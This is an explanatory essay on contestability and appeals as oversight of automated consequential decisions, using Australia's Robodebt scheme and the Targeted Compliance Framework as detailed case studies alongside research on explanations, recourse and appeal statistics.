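# Contestability and Appeal as Oversight of Consequential Decisions by AI Agents

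## Robodebt and the routes for challenging an official decision

Robodebt was an automated debt-recovery scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits through its Centrelink program, compared the earnings people had declared while on benefit with what their employers had reported to the tax office. A computer system turned the mismatches into debts. The method was unreliable and, as the government eventually conceded, unlawful. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people.

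Some of those people could see at once that the debt was wrong, because they knew when they had worked. An appeal can bring that knowledge to someone who can act on it. It may cancel the person's debt, and it can also alert the organisation to a fault, possibly one that affects thousands of other files. Appeals can therefore serve as oversight of any system that makes consequential decisions, meaning decisions that materially change someone's money, care, work, housing, liberty or legal position. Robodebt is a good case for studying how well this works, because few administrative failures are so well documented. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents.

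The scheme started from 866,857 possible overpayments that the department had found in records for the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13. Pilots ran in 2015, and staff applied the new approach by hand from July that year. The department put the process online for about 1,000 people in July 2016 and began the full online rollout that September. It was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, according to the commission's overview, available in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income, which had been the core of the method. The commission reported in July 2023.

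### How averaging produced a debt

Under Australian law, the benefits in question depended on a person's income in each fortnight. Someone who earned well in one fortnight and nothing in the next was due support in the second, whatever their annual income. Tax records lack that detail because employers report a total and the period it covers, which may be the whole financial year.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment approving an earlier settlement, describes how the department's system spread the reported pay evenly over the fortnights under review and compared the result with what the person had declared for each one. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the person received a letter asking them to confirm or correct the figures. Unless the person gave an answer that the department accepted, the system used the averaged figure to raise a debt.

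In a simplified example with invented figures, someone earns A$1,200 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends 13 fortnights on benefit, correctly declaring no earnings. The employer reports total pay of A$15,600 and gives the whole year as the period of employment. Averaging divides A$15,600 by 26 and assigns A$600 to every fortnight. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight, an income of A$600 should have reduced it by half of A$450, or A$225.

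| | Fortnights 1–13 (working) | Fortnights 14–26 (on benefit) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | A$1,200 | A$0 |
| Averaged pay per fortnight | A$600 | A$600 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | no benefit claimed | A$0 |
| Reduction implied by averaged pay | no benefit claimed | A$225 |
| Alleged overpayment over 13 fortnights | none | A$2,925 |

The person owes nothing but receives a demand for A$2,925. The department also added a 10 per cent "recovery fee" to many debts, which would bring this one to A$3,217.50.

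The figures and arithmetic in the calculation are all correct. The debt comes entirely from the assumption that the pay arrived evenly across the year. If the employer had reported the actual dates of the job, the same division would have put A$1,200 in each working fortnight and nothing in the others, and there would have been no debt. The real income tests had other features, such as credits that let people keep more of their benefit when they took up casual work, but the error arose in the same way.

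Deanna Amato, who later brought a test case in the Federal Court, had almost exactly this history. She worked full-time for the first six months of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed Austudy, a student payment. The department averaged her pay over all twelve months.

Her pattern of work was common. Peter Whiteford analysed departmental data for the royal commission and summarised the results in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. He found that few benefit recipients with earnings had a stable income across a financial year: fewer than 3 per cent on youth payments, around 5 per cent on Austudy and Newstart (the main unemployment benefit), and between 5 and 10 per cent on parenting payments. Of the others, more than 80 per cent had periods when their income was over A$200 a fortnight away from their own average. The method's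 assumption of a stable income was therefore wrong for nearly everyone to whom it could apply.

Averaging could also work in a person's favour, as the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman noted in an early investigation of the scheme, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). When his office asked whether the department had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, the department said it had not.

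### What the earlier manual checks did

Matching benefit records against tax records was an old practice. Before Robodebt, it produced roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. The department ranked them by risk and gave about the top 20,000 to compliance officers, who treated each discrepancy as a reason to look further. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and asked for payslips. If the payslips did not settle the matter, the officer could use legal powers to obtain payroll records from the employer. The officer then entered the person's actual fortnightly earnings into a debt calculator.

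Staff could use averaging in this process too, but only after trying every other way of finding the actual income. The department acknowledged the danger in its guidelines, including the case in the example above, where spreading income from a part-year job over twelve months would give a wrong result if the person was due the full rate for the rest of the year.

These checks caught mistakes. Glenn reported that between 2007 and 2010, the share of discrepancies that led to no debt recovery after staff contacted the person ranged from about a sixth to about a quarter. Sometimes the explanation was trivial, such as when a person had declared wages from "Maccas" but the tax office held the company's formal name, and an officer could see that the two were the same employer.

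Robodebt dropped most of this work. The department treated the employer's annual figure as enough to establish a debt, stopped asking employers for payroll records, and left the person to disprove the result. It wanted the whole exchange to happen online, with as little staff time as possible, because the savings depended on it. Averaging, previously a last resort, became the usual method. By 27 January 2017, according to the commission's overview in Tasmanian Times, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging, 99,404 people in all.

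The department now sent as many notices in a week as it had done manual reviews in a year, and this also changed the kind of file it handled. The commission thought officers had probably found most of the money already, because they had reviewed the 20,000 riskiest files for each of the past years. That left a very large number of weaker cases, which got the lighter check.

### Four ways to challenge a decision

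Upfront review is any check made before a decision takes effect, such as legal advice, testing, an audit or approval by an official. At Robodebt, it included the compliance officer's work on each file and the advice of government lawyers who warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not fit the legislation. Once the department set that advice aside and took the officers out of most cases, correcting a wrong debt depended largely on the person who received it.

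That person could challenge the decision in several ways. The most immediate was internal review, in which the organisation that made the decision reconsiders it. At Centrelink, an Authorised Review Officer does this. The officer is a senior staff member who took no part in the original decision, according to agency guidance on the freedom-of-information site Right to Know. The officer can affirm, vary or overturn the decision, and sends the person a letter with the reasons, the facts and the law or guidelines behind the outcome, as AustLII's *Social security appeals process* sets out. A person gets one such review per decision under the current procedures of Services Australia, the department's successor.

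Robodebt also had a more informal step, which the department called reassessment. The person supplied new information and the department recalculated the debt, as many times as necessary. One woman, whom Glenn calls Ms C, had studied and worked casually for several employers in 2013. She received a debt of A$4,386.09, asked for a reassessment in November 2016 and later sent in payslips. In January 2017, after a manual reassessment, the department reduced the debt to A$507.55. The reduction came from better information, and nobody had to decide whether averaging was a proper way to establish a debt.

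The next step is merits review, in which an independent body takes the decision-maker's place and makes a fresh decision on all the evidence. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal did this for Centrelink cases until 14 October 2024, when the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced it. A person had to go through internal review first. The tribunal then had wide powers to make a new decision, such as by granting a benefit that Centrelink had refused or restoring one that it had cancelled, as the Tasmanian Legal Handbook's *Social Security Appeals* explains. Its decisions bind the agency. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* describes merits review as intended to be simpler and more approachable than court while still being enforceable.

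*Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a lecture by the judge Kyrou (2024), describes how the tribunal heard these cases at two levels in the Robodebt years. The first hearing was private and inquisitorial, meaning that the tribunal member led the questioning, and the applicant was normally the only party present. Either side could challenge the result by asking for a second merits review, where both had to appear and argue against each other. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases, but the scheme continued.

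Judicial review is narrower, because a court examines whether a decision was lawful and usually does not remake it. In the worked example, a tribunal would ask what the person earned in each fortnight, find that they earned nothing, and set the debt to zero. A court would ask whether the law allows an agency to find a debt from an averaged figure alone. If it does not, the court can declare the decision invalid or send it back for the agency to make again. The person gets less from the court in one respect, since it will not normally work out the right amount. But the answer to a legal question applies to everyone in the same position, so the court cases mattered far beyond the sums at stake in them.

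Amato took her case to the Federal Court. Murphy noted that in November 2019 the government consented to a declaration that her debt was invalid. Few benefit recipients could have done the same unaided. Appeals within Centrelink and to the tribunal are free, but a Federal Court case is not, and the Queensland Law Handbook recommends getting expert legal advice before starting one.

An ombudsman is an independent official outside this ladder of appeals. Ombudsmen investigate complaints, and sometimes whole systems, and usually recommend changes rather than order them. They can look into problems that a tribunal deciding one person's debt would have little reason to pursue, such as a badly written letter or a rushed rollout. Glenn opened his investigation after a run of complaints, 241 of them about the online system between November 2016 and January 2017. He made eight recommendations, including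 one to evaluate the system properly before expanding it.

The department could respond quickly on practical matters. On 6 January 2017 the ombudsman's office suggested that the letters to recipients include the compliance team's telephone number, and two weeks later they did. The investigation achieved much less on the debts themselves. Glenn accepted that they were accurate on the information the department held, and did not question in his report whether averaging had any basis in law. He also had no power to cancel debts.

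### Robodebt and AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through several steps and acts through tools, for instance by changing a record or stopping a payment. Robodebt followed fixed rules that people had written. It did not learn from data or choose its next step, so it was not an AI agent.

Robodebt's review channels are still informative, because an appeal concerns a decision and its effects on someone, whatever kind of system produced the decision. Robodebt also had some of the features that make agents hard to oversee. In most cases it turned raw data into a demand for money without an official considering the file, and it repeated one fault across a very large number of people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review wherever government automates decisions, along with a plain-language explanation of the process and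 access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms.

If anything, Robodebt was an easy case to review, because anyone with a set of payslips and a calculator could redo the sum and find the mistake. A reviewer would have to reconstruct much more if the decision came from an agent that reads documents, weighs them and takes a different sequence of steps each time.

Other countries have had comparable failures, and not only in welfare. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits. Michigan's unemployment agency, relying on an automated system called MiDAS, wrongly accused tens of thousands of claimants of fraud between 2013 and 2015. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches over accounting shortfalls produced by its faulty Horizon software. South Africa's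 social security agency has used automated checks against bank and government records to turn down applicants for a monthly relief grant introduced during the COVID-19 pandemic.

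## What contestability means

Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to have a decision re-examined and, if it is wrong, changed. Formal channels do not guarantee this ability. People who received Robodebt demands had several formal ways to challenge them, and the scheme still ran for four years. A right of appeal is of little use to people who cannot find out what to dispute or how to prove their case.

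In 2019, while Robodebt was still running, an Australian government discussion paper proposed contestability as a principle for AI. It called for "an efficient process" through which a person could challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". According to Pursuit (2021), a University of Melbourne publication, this was the first such framework to include contestability by name. Many commenters wanted to know what exactly a person could contest, which might be the data, how the system handled the data, or the choice to use an algorithm at all.

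### Explanation, recourse and human oversight

An explanation of a decision can be accurate and still leave the person affected with no way to show that the decision is wrong. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73. They know why the organisation turned them down, but they cannot check the score, compare themselves with similar people or see what result a corrected record would have produced.

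Algorithmic recourse is advice on what to change to get a better result next time. A rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have secured an interview. The advice is based on the assumption that the rejection was correct, and it applies to future decisions, whereas someone who contests a decision wants that decision changed. Recourse would have been useless to many people caught up in Robodebt, because they had declared their earnings correctly every fortnight and had nothing to change.

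Human oversight usually means that people in the organisation using a system look for its mistakes and correct them. A bank, for example, might have an employee check every loan application on which its model has low confidence. The bank decides which applications the employee sees, so mistakes the model makes with high confidence go uncorrected. Contestability lets applicants who know about such a mistake send their application to the employee, which they otherwise could not do.

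### A formal definition

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, turn the idea into a definition by comparing the decision someone received with the one they should have received. In the case of a loan, the bank wants to know whether the applicant will repay. It cannot observe this in advance, so it estimates a probability from features such as income and existing debts. That gives three decisions to compare:

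- The *normatively correct* decision follows the truth: approve the people who will repay and reject those who will not.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is the best one the features allow. If x stands for the applicant's true features and p(x) for the real probability that someone with those features repays, the bank should approve when p(x) > τ. The threshold τ expresses how much risk the bank accepts.
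- The *actual* decision uses the model's estimate of that probability and the features as the bank has recorded them. Either can be wrong.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. Suppose a bank approves loans when its model estimates the probability of repayment at above 0.8. The model gives one applicant 0.7 because the bank's records wrongly include a court judgment against someone with the same name. Without the judgment, the estimate would be 0.9, so the rejection is epistemically contestable if the model is otherwise sound. If the bank instead rejects an applicant with hopeless finances who later wins the lottery and would have repaid, the rejection is normatively incorrect, but nobody could have shown that at the time.

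Benefit debts are easier to contest in this respect than predictions about whether someone will repay a loan, because they depend on past events. A payslip can settle whether someone earned money in a given fortnight.

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. One is proof that a recorded feature is wrong, as with the misplaced court judgment. Another, which they call overruling evidence, is relevant information that the system never considered. For example, if software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and the essay's version history.

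The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, and different choices can yield models that perform equally well overall but disagree about a particular person. If 30 out of 100 such models would approve an applicant and 70 would reject her, at least 30 of them are wrong about her, whatever the right answer is. This is a good reason to review her case but only weak grounds for reversing the decision, because the guaranteed share of wrong models is the share in the smaller group, which can never exceed half.

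### Why explanations are not enough

Counterfactual explanations are a popular way to explain automated decisions. They describe a change to the person's details that would have changed the result, such as "You would have got the loan if your income were $5,000 higher." They are easy to produce and understand, and the organisation does not have to reveal how its model works.

A comparison with a similar case is a logically weak ground for a challenge. Suppose an applicant learns that a nearly identical person would have got the loan. Even if the two ought to receive the same answer, the comparison shows only that one of the decisions is wrong, and it may be the other person's approval.

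*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) raises the more practical problem that many counterfactuals are true at once. Kenji, a rejected job applicant, might have got the job with another year's experience, and might also have got it if he were white. Only the second fact would help him contest the decision, and an employer hiding discrimination would tell him only the first. A thorough check for discrimination also requires many counterfactuals, because a model might penalise a combination of characteristics without penalising any of them alone. Two yes-or-no characteristics require three counterfactuals, and ten require 1,023.

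Kenji would at least recognise the useful counterfactual if he saw it, but others would not. Huang and Grote discuss the real case of Kyle Behm, an applicant for low-skill service jobs whom employers rejected after personality tests. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, needed to do more than learn that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to connect his result to his condition and show, from earlier job reports, that the condition did not affect his work. Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a caseworker who knows what to ask.

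Stewart draws on 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025 to argue that access to evidence matters. In the disputes that had ended, claimants with some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93 per cent), compared with 1 of 11 (9 per cent) for claimants without it. The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference, and all four claimants who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

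These numbers cannot show that access to evidence causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers tend not to take cases they cannot prove, and a strong case may itself persuade a judge to order disclosure. One person did the coding, which may also have widened the gap. In borderline cases, claimants who could make a specific, testable claim about the system counted as having partial access, and those who could make only a general claim counted as having none. The measure of access therefore partly reflects how strong the case already was.

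Stewart proposes giving people a right to run up to 50 tests on the system after an adverse decision. In an invented example, a 58-year-old called Maria gets a score of 0.42 from a hiring system that requires 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to try alternative inputs, so all three papers make much the same practical proposal. They differ on how much the person must show. Freiesleben and colleagues ask for evidence that should overturn a decision, while Huang and Grote ask only for enough to trigger a review. The lower standard suits an appeal better, since a person outside the organisation can rarely prove an error before a review begins.

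They also make different assumptions about the organisation. The formal definition works best when the organisation shares the person's interest in a correct answer, as a bank does with an applicant who will repay. Huang and Grote expect the organisation to resist, and Stewart would add compulsory records and penalties. Robodebt fits Huang and Grote's expectation, because the department's savings depended on not checking.

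### Four test cases

A wrong input is the simplest thing to contest. Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage because its file still lists a debt that they have paid off. To dispute the entry, they need to see the record and prove that it is out of date. Huang and Grote point out that a bank could catch such errors more easily by asking applicants to confirm their details than by sending them counterfactual explanations.

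In Robodebt the input, a person's annual pay, was often correct, but the averaging rule was unlawful. Someone with payslips could dispute the amount, and the payslips would count as overruling evidence under the formal definition. But a successful dispute over the amount left the rule in place for everyone else. To contest the rule, a person had to know that the department had averaged their income and that the law required more than averaging. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately exclude such challenges. Their definition holds decision-makers to the decision-makers' own standards, so it does not cover the objection that a standard is itself unlawful.

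A lawful rule can also produce a harsh result when an agency applies it correctly. For example, a person might miss the deadline for claiming a benefit by one day because they were in hospital. If the law allows exceptions, they can ask for one, provided they know that exceptions exist, who can grant them and what they must prove. If the law allows none, no appeal can change the result and their dispute is with the legislature, though an ombudsman might still recommend changing the rule.

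Finally, a faulty method sometimes gives the right answer. Averaging would have produced the correct debt for the few people whose earnings were steady all year. A tribunal would confirm the amount, but a court could still find that the department had no lawful basis for establishing a debt that way. To raise that point, the person would need to know how the department had calculated the debt, which they couldn't tell from the amount alone.

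Under the formal definition, this person has no grounds to contest the decision, because it matches the truth. Huang and Grote allow more objections to the method. On their account, an applicant who shows that race changed the result can demand a review without first proving that they deserved the job. But few people who are told the correct amount they owe will ask how an agency calculated it, so appeals are a poor way to find faulty methods that happen to give correct results.

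*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader definition that includes influence over a system's future decisions. It also calls for organisations to study patterns in the challenges they receive. Contestability would then cover an unlawful rule like averaging, although one person with one debt would struggle to see the pattern.

### Correcting errors and giving people an answer

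Besides correcting errors, contestability is meant to treat people as entitled to an answer. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on the political theorists Philip Pettit and Pierre Rosanvallon, who hold that the ability to contest decisions keeps authority answerable as well as accurate. On this view, the person who missed the deadline is owed a hearing and a reason even if they are certain to lose.

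An organisation can correct errors or make people feel fairly treated without doing both. For example, it could correct errors through internal audits while never replying to complaints, or answer every complaint politely without ever changing a decision. Oversight depends on errors being found, so evidence that people feel fairly treated does not show that an appeal system provides oversight.

Experiments have tested whether the chance to appeal makes people see a process as fairer. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people a story about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected. Each person saw one of 24 versions, in which Kim could not contest the decision, could send new information to the same system, or could ask a different person to make a new decision. The versions also varied in whether the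 bank explained its decision, whether an employee checked uncertain cases, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

Both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem fairer, with no significant difference between them. Checks by an employee had no detectable effect. But the improvement came mainly from a question about whether Kim could get the outcome corrected, which is close to asking whether an appeal existed. Even with an appeal, participants thought Kim had little say in the process. Their average rating of Kim's say, on a scale from −3 to 3, rose from −1.84 with no appeal to −0.81 with new information and −0.65 with a new decision-maker.

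Other results are less encouraging. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios) tested several forms of appeal against social media moderation decisions, and none made the process seem fairer than having no appeal. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain, including benefit recipients. According to the Max Planck Society's summary of the study, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not overcome recipients' basic opposition to it.

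Perceived fairness is not evidence of accuracy. In an experiment described in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), researchers told participants at random that an algorithm had passed or failed them. Those told they had failed rated the process about one point less fair on a seven-point scale. Because the verdicts were random, the gap cannot reflect a difference in accuracy. Something similar could happen with averaging, because it sometimes worked in a person's favour. Someone who owed more than the department demanded would have had little reason to call the result unfair.

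## Why appeals find some errors that upfront review misses

The argument for treating appeals as oversight, and not only as a remedy for the person who appeals, has four premises:

- Affected people hold facts that the system lacks.
- They have a strong reason to look for mistakes.
- Real cases include situations that nobody tested.
- A reviewer from outside the organisation does not share the assumptions of the people who designed the system.

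If these are true, appeals should reveal some errors that upfront review missed, though not necessarily most of them.

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework provides good evidence about the facts that affected people hold. It requires unemployed people on benefits to do things like attend appointments and apply for jobs, and they lose money if they repeatedly fail to. Private companies under government contract record most of the failures. Before imposing a penalty, Services Australia staff investigate and talk to the person. Between April 2022 and July 2024, they investigated 18,170 recorded failures and rejected 27 per cent of them after that conversation, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). In about a fifth of the rejected cases, a medical condition had kept the person from complying. In another fifth, the person had been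 confused, for example by turning up on the wrong day. In 7 per cent, there had been no failure.

These conversations were a routine step and not appeals, so the 27 per cent does not depend on who chose to complain, though it does depend on who could explain themselves. The Commonwealth Ombudsman looked at examples of these investigations and of a related assessment, and found that people's ability to speak up for themselves and their willingness to share private details with a stranger mattered most.

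Someone facing a demand for several thousand dollars has a reason to look for mistakes and will spend an afternoon searching old bank statements. No official with a long list of files could do that for each one. But people have this motive only when an error hurts them, so they do not appeal against debts that were set too low.

Within months, Robodebt's online system ran into several situations that nobody had tested. It sometimes deleted income details that people had already declared, and it counted the same earnings twice when it failed to match employer names, according to the royal commission's overview in Tasmanian Times. The department had planned to test the screens on users in 2017, after the full rollout. More thorough testing would have caught some of these errors, but combinations of events are hard to anticipate. In the Targeted Compliance Framework, a fix for two earlier software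 errors created another, which affected 73 people. It trapped them in the penalty stage when someone removed a mark from their record at the wrong moment.

The premise about outside reviewers is the weakest. An outside reviewer might not question the organisation's assumptions, and an insider sometimes does.

### What has to go right

For an appeal to work as oversight, several things must happen, and Australian cases show each of them failing:

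- **The person learns of the decision.** Some people first heard of their Robodebt from a debt collector, because the department had written to an old address.
- **They can disprove it.** Robodebt reached back as long as five years, while the department's own website had advised people to keep payslips for six months.
- **They reach a reviewer who is able to disagree.** In the Targeted Compliance Framework, nobody can appeal against the assessment that moves a person into the stage where they can lose money.
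- **The organisation applies the result to similar cases.** When the tribunal rejected averaging, the department corrected that person's debt and went on averaging everyone else's income.
- **The person is protected during the challenge and repaid after it.** In the penalty stage of the Targeted Compliance Framework, payments stop as soon as a provider records a failure, so people must argue their case without an income.

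Applying the result to similar cases distinguishes oversight from individual justice. Without this step, an appeal that meets every other condition corrects one decision but leaves the fault in place. Protection and repayment are matters of fairness, but they also affect how many errors come to light, because people who cannot wait for a result, or who expect to get nothing back, have little reason to appeal.

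### The warning that Robodebt's planners left out

Government lawyers saw Robodebt's central flaw before the scheme began, so it would be misleading to say that upfront review "missed" it.

In late 2014, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its in-house lawyers about the idea. The lawyers were concerned that averaging might be inconsistent with a law based on actual fortnightly income, and policy staff advised that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong. The Department of Human Services passed on part of this advice in February 2015, when it told ministers in a briefing that the scheme would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed the briefing on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes.

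By 3 March officials had a proposal ready for Cabinet. It did not mention legal risks and said that no legislation was needed. It avoided the problem by leaving out averaging and stating, falsely, that the way the department assessed income would not change.

The commission did not accept that this was a misunderstanding. The new proposal still involved as many reviews and expected savings of A$1.1 billion, compared with A$1.2 billion in the February briefing, so nobody closely involved could have believed that averaging had been dropped. Making averaging legal would also have meant retroactively changing the rules under which people had received their benefits, which the commission thought was certain to meet opposition from parliament and the public.

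The ombudsman's 2017 investigation did not make the warning public. The Department of Social Services sent investigators new in-house legal advice that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no legislation or case law. When they pressed for earlier advice, officials produced the 2014 document and said the scheme had since changed to let people correct the figures. This was untrue, because the plan had always allowed corrections. As described earlier, Glenn's report did not address the legal question.

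These departments would have learned nothing about averaging from an appeal that their own lawyers had not already told them. But an appeal could put the question of averaging to someone who had no stake in the savings and had to answer it. Tribunal members did answer it in several cases, and the department disregarded their rulings as easily as it had the legal advice. If an organisation already knows about a fault and wants to keep it, appeals help only when someone can make the organisation act on the result.

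The errors in individual debts are a much clearer case of something upfront review misses. The lawyers who gave advice in 2014 could not have known that Deanna Amato had stopped work halfway through a financial year. Only she and her employer knew the dates, and the department had stopped asking employers.

### The law that changed while the software did not

Officials overlooked a legal flaw in the Targeted Compliance Framework, and appeals do not seem to have found it either.

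A person in the framework's penalty stage loses one week's payment for a first failure and two weeks' for a second. For a third, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) and Services Australia would cancel the payment, so the person lost at least four weeks of income and had to reapply. Until an amendment took effect on 8 April 2022, officials had to impose the penalty unless they were satisfied that the person had a reasonable excuse. The amendment replaced "must" with "may" and also required officials to consider whether cancellation was an appropriate response. The government's notes on the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

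Neither agency changed the software. When an official recorded that someone had no reasonable excuse, the system immediately cancelled their payment without anyone considering whether it should. This happened 985 times to 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concluded that all of these cancellations were unlawful.

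Upfront review came close to preventing the error. In April 2021, while DEWR was drafting the amendment, Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said that a meeting to discuss its questions was "critically important". The agencies met within days, and DEWR then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not to change them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again. Inside DEWR, the policy team assumed the lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the new wording.

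Later checks missed the same problem. Services Australia's quality checkers looked for decisions that the legislation did not support, but the agency assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules, which describe what the system should do. Software that correctly follows an unlawful rule will pass such a test.

Outside lawyers advising DEWR on a different issue noticed the fault in September 2023, after some 17 months. This supports the premise about outsiders, although these outsiders were not hearing an appeal. DEWR then took almost ten months to stop the cancellations. It waited nearly six weeks before formally asking for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and acted on 4 July. In the Commonwealth Ombudsman's view, DEWR had put the risk of delay on job seekers instead of carrying it itself.

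The Commonwealth Ombudsman's detailed timeline records no case of anyone raising the point on appeal. Someone may have done so without it being recorded, since DEWR could not tell the Ombudsman how many provider decisions job seekers had challenged over those two years, or the outcomes of their complaints about providers.

The flaw would have been hard to spot. The standard cancellation letter said only that the person lacked a reasonable excuse, and it mentioned the right to a review in small print at the end. Anyone who appealed would naturally have argued that they did have an excuse. To raise the real flaw, they would have had to know that Parliament had changed one word in the statute and that the software still followed the old wording. Even a successful appeal might not have exposed it. A tribunal makes a fresh decision, so it could have considered the person's circumstances and restored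 the payment without anyone noticing that the original official had never considered them.

The people affected were also poorly placed to bring a legal challenge. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those whose payments the system unlawfully cancelled, compared with 16 per cent of people using the providers' services. About a quarter of the whole group had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

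Internal checks were better than appeals at detecting other errors in the same software. In April 2020 DEWR's own IT staff discovered that the system was keeping some people in the penalty stage for too long, and staff later found three related errors. Together the four affected 1,326 people. The World Socialist Web Site (2025) reported on a paper by Economic Justice Australia, a legal advocacy group, about an IT problem affecting the same number of people, none of whom had ever complained. This is unsurprising, because a person would need to know exactly when the system should have released them. However, DEWR did not fix the error its staff had found in April 2020 until August and September 2023.

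DEWR later reviewed all 985 cancellations for compensation. It could recommend payment for 603 people from its own records and asked another 361 for more information. Only 54 of them (15 per cent) replied, and DEWR recommended payment for 37 of those. DEWR had sent all 361 a letter inviting them to respond, and they might have received money if they did. Appealing takes more initiative than replying to a letter, so silence is weak evidence that people agree with a decision.

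The penalties remain paused. DEWR restarted two other parts of the framework on 26 October 2026, according to its page on the framework, last updated that month. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's secretary, Duggan, expected the penalties to return in the first quarter of 2027, with people involved in key parts of each decision.

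### What appeal numbers can and cannot reveal

Organisations often cite their appeal figures as evidence of how accurate their decisions are. The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, and the overturn rate is the share of decided appeals in which the reviewer changes the decision. A simple model with invented numbers shows how little we can infer from these rates about the decisions that nobody appeals.

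Suppose an agency makes 100,000 adverse decisions and 20 per cent of them are wrong. People appeal against 2 per cent of the wrong decisions and 0.2 per cent of the right ones. Reviewers overturn 90 per cent of the wrong decisions that reach them and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the right ones.

- There are 20,000 wrong decisions, which lead to 400 appeals. Reviewers overturn 360.
- There are 80,000 right decisions, which lead to 160 appeals. Reviewers overturn 8.
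- In total, reviewers hear 560 appeals and overturn 368, an overturn rate of 66 per cent.
- Of the original errors, 19,640 remain.

The overturn rate and the share of all decisions overturned can both be correct and still be far from the true error rate, which here is 20 per cent. A critic could cite the overturn rate to claim that two-thirds of the agency's decisions are wrong. The agency could reply that reviewers overturned only 368 of 100,000 decisions, or less than 0.4 per cent.

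More appeals data of the same kind would not settle the argument. The overturn rate depends on how much likelier people are to appeal against a wrong decision than a right one, and the agency cannot observe this. Very different situations can therefore produce identical statistics:

| Wrong decisions | Appeal rate, wrong decisions | Appeal rate, right decisions | Appeals | Overturned | Original errors left |
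|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20% | 0.16% | 560 | 368 | 1,640 |
| 20,000 | 2% | 0.20% | 560 | 368 | 19,640 |
| 40,000 | 1% | 0.27% | 560 | 368 | 39,640 |

An agency that saw only its appeals could not tell which row described it. In the top row, the system is fairly accurate and the people affected know how to appeal. In the bottom row, the system gets four in ten decisions wrong, and almost nobody harmed by these errors appeals.

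A random audit, which fully re-examines decisions chosen at random whether or not anyone complained, can tell them apart. Suppose the same reviewers audit 400 of the 100,000 decisions in the original example. On average, the sample will contain 80 wrong decisions, of which they flag 72, and 320 right ones, of which they wrongly flag 16. They flag 88 in total, or 22 per cent, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

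The agency can also correct for its reviewers' mistakes if it knows how often they make them. The reviewers flag 90 per cent of wrong decisions and 5 per cent of right ones, so the flagged share equals the true error rate times 0.90, plus the share of right decisions times 0.05. The flagged share is 22 per cent, so the true error rate is (0.22 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 20 per cent.

The audit corrected only 72 wrong decisions, while the appeals corrected 360. But the agency learned from the audit that it has around 20,000 errors to deal with, which it could not have learned from the 560 appeals, or even from ten times as many.

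### Robodebt and Medicare Advantage

Robodebt's appeal figures led to this kind of dispute. From July 2016 to the end of March 2018, 450 people took a Robodebt to the tribunal for a first hearing, according to the Australian Greens' *A third of appeals over robo-debts have debts aside by AAT* (2018). The tribunal had decided 416 of these cases, leaving 265 debts unchanged, varying 10 and setting aside 141. Rachel Siewert, a Greens senator, argued that a set-aside rate of one in three should raise concerns about the other debts.

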